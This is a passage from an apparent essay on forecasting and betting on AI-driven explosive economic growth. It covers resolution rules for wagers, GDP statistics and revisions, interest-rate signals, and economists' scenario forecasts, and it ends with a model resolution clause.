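- Growth counts only relative to the highest quarterly figure recorded up to a year earlier. In the spring of 2021, American GDP was about 12 percent higher than a year before, but barely above its peak at the end of 2019. A larger rebound of the same kind wouldn't win the bet.
- Only human beings count as population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.
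- The fast-growth side wins as soon as the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes a qualifying figure. If the figure is between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the bettors wait for BEA's third estimate. Revisions after that don't reopen the bet.

If the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario came true, growth in 2030 would be close enough to 15 percent for that last rule to matter. The bet doesn't test the 30 percent threshold, though, because growth of 20 percent would win it.

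Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders have bet on the 30 percent threshold. According to *Explosive Growth Bet*, a post on the blog Bet On It, Barnett wins if real gross world product exceeds 130 percent of its previous yearly peak by 1 January 2043. This condition is Erdil and Besiroglu's definition with a deadline. He also wins if the world's energy consumption rises to 130 percent of its previous peak. The energy condition can capture growth that price statistics miss, but it means the odds of the bet aren't simply the odds of 30 percent growth.

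### Current growth and official statistics

American growth in late 2026 is far below all of these thresholds. 凤凰网's *华尔街集体预警* (2026), a Chinese report on forecasts that Bloomberg gathered from Wall Street banks, puts growth for the year at 2.6 percent. The banks expect between 1.9 and 2.5 percent in 2027, mainly because they think growth in AI investment has passed its peak.

In June, the World Bank projected that the world economy would grow 2.5 percent in 2026, the weakest year outside recessions in almost two decades (Lichtenberg, *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'*, 2026). Oxford Economics' *2027 economic outlook* (2026) forecasts a return to between 2.8 and 3 percent. World growth would have to rise about twelvefold from the World Bank's figure to reach 30 percent.

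BEA publishes three estimates of a quarter's GDP, about one, two and three months after the quarter ends, and revises the figures again in later years. According to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), the second estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was higher than the first. Revisions might become larger during explosive growth, because statisticians fill gaps in early data partly by assuming that recent trends have continued.

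World figures take longer. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives a first estimate of a year's growth in the *World Economic Outlook* the following April and updates it in October. Some countries report late or revise heavily, so October is a better time to settle a bet.

#### Removing the effect of data-centre construction

To estimate how much data-centre construction adds to GDP growth, multiply the growth rate of this spending by its share of GDP and subtract the additional imports. Econbrowser reports that the largest cloud companies plan to spend $500 billion more than in 2026. That is about 1.6 percent of American GDP, so it could add at most 1.6 percentage points to growth in a year. The actual effect will be much smaller, because many of the chips are imported, some of the data centres will be in other countries, and part of the increase will go on higher prices.

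If the companies kept spending at the new level the following year, construction would add nothing more to growth, and if they cut back, it would reduce growth. Economists in the survey that Econbrowser describes named a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of the next recession, though most don't expect a recession soon.

A forecaster can exclude construction and then check whether total factor productivity (TFP) has risen, and whether it has risen most in the industries that use AI most. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) did most of the analysis for *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* in June and found only a small effect on productivity so far. They think the recent acceleration probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and they note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

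Spending on data centres alone could hardly push GDP growth past 30 percent. If it made up 2 percent of GDP, it would have to grow more than fourteenfold in a single year to lift GDP growth from 3 to 30 percent.

### Early signals

#### Interest rates

In Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's model, expecting TAI discourages saving and so raises long-term real interest rates. This happens whether people expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them, so high rates couldn't show which of the two investors expected. The standard equation for the case of growth is

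$$r = \rho + \eta g,$$

where *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is expected growth in consumption per person. As in Korinek and Suh's model, *ρ* stands for impatience and *η* for reluctance to postpone consumption. With *ρ* at 1 percent and *η* at 1, growth of 2 percent gives an interest rate of 3 percent, while growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

An uncertain explosion has a much weaker effect. Suppose investors think growth will be 2 percent for 20 years, and that it may then jump to 30 percent for ten. The rate on a 30-year bond depends on how likely they think the jump is:

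| Chance of the jump | Real interest rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

A bond pays the same amount whether or not growth explodes, but people need the money far more if it doesn't, so the bond's price depends mostly on the future without an explosion. Low interest rates are good evidence that investors aren't confident that growth will explode before the bond matures, but they are weak evidence against a one in five chance of an explosion decades from now.

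Interest rates also rise for other reasons. The banks in the Bloomberg report expect the Federal Reserve to raise rates two or three times in the following four months to reduce inflation. The companies building data centres also borrow heavily, which can push rates up whether or not investors expect explosive growth. Rates on long-term inflation-protected bonds are a better guide to expectations about AI than the Federal Reserve's rate, but they also reflect other factors.

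#### Productivity, wages and use

Karger and colleagues also asked economists for other figures under each level of AI progress, so later data can be compared with their answers. These are the median forecasts for 2030:

| Measure | Starting point | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Growth in labour productivity | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
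| Labour's share of output | 55.5% | 55.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% |
| Working hours helped by generative AI | 3.4% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| Share of US electricity that AI uses | 1% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% |

GDP growth is a poor way to tell these futures apart. The growth forecasts for the slow and rapid scenarios differ by only 1.3 percentage points, and both fall within the 1 to 4 percent range that the median economist considered 80 percent likely overall. Forecasts of AI use at work and AI's share of electricity differ about threefold between the scenarios, so these measures should show much sooner how fast AI is progressing and spreading.

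TFP growth is closer to the threshold itself, but it is noisy from year to year. The economists expect it to average 2 percent a year, about twice its recent rate, in 2025–2029 if AI progress is rapid. On that forecast, AI that surpassed people at most tasks would still not raise TFP growth to the research agenda's threshold of three to five times the historical average.

A fall in labour's share would suggest that machines are replacing workers faster than new work appears. It could also come from weaker unions or less competition between firms, so a drop of a point or two is weak evidence of automation. The share can also stay stable while automation continues, as in the model of Aghion and his co-authors. A drop to 45 percent within a few years would be much harder to explain without AI. The economists expect a share that low only in 2050, and only if progress is rapid.

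None of these measures alone would show that 30 percent growth was coming. A forecaster should also look for a large rise in the share of output that people invest, and for general-purpose robots cheap enough to replace workers.

### A model resolution clause

A forecaster could combine the wording proposed earlier with the lessons of the two bets:

> The event has occurred if real gross world product exceeded 130 percent of its highest earlier annual value in each of three consecutive calendar years ending no later than 2060. The judge calculates gross world product from the IMF's yearly world growth rates at market exchange rates, all taken from the October *World Economic Outlook* that follows the third year. If gross world product in any of the three years is between 129.5 and 130.5 percent of the earlier peak, the judge uses the next October's edition instead. Later revisions do not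 change the result. If the IMF no longer publishes these figures, three named people choose the closest substitute. If a catastrophe has left no usable statistics, the event has not occurred. AI caused the event if at least two of the three people judge that growth would have failed the 130 percent test had AI not improved after 2025.

The first paragraph needs a deadline because without one, someone who bets that explosive growth will happen could never lose. Under the three-year rule, if growth passed 30 percent in 2036, the judge couldn't confirm it until October 2039. Anyone who wants a warning should therefore also make a forecast for a lower threshold, such as 5 percent growth in the United States.

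The IMF figure suits the clause because the IMF updates each country's weight as economies change, which comes close to annual chaining. The World Bank instead adds countries together at the prices and exchange rates of a fixed year. In a single edition, all three years and the earlier peak come from the same set of revisions. The half-point margin follows Moll's bet and keeps a small statistical correction from deciding the outcome.

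The substitute rule is useful because some of the survey respondents who forecast the fastest growth thought that the United States might no longer exist, or that much of the economy might be in space. The rule about catastrophes specifies how to count futures in which AI destroys the economy instead of enlarging it. Without this rule, two people who agreed on every risk could still give different probabilities.

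The question of whether AI caused the growth comes last and needs its own probability, because it requires judgement and the growth test doesn't. If the judges can't agree on the cause, they can still settle bets that were only on growth.
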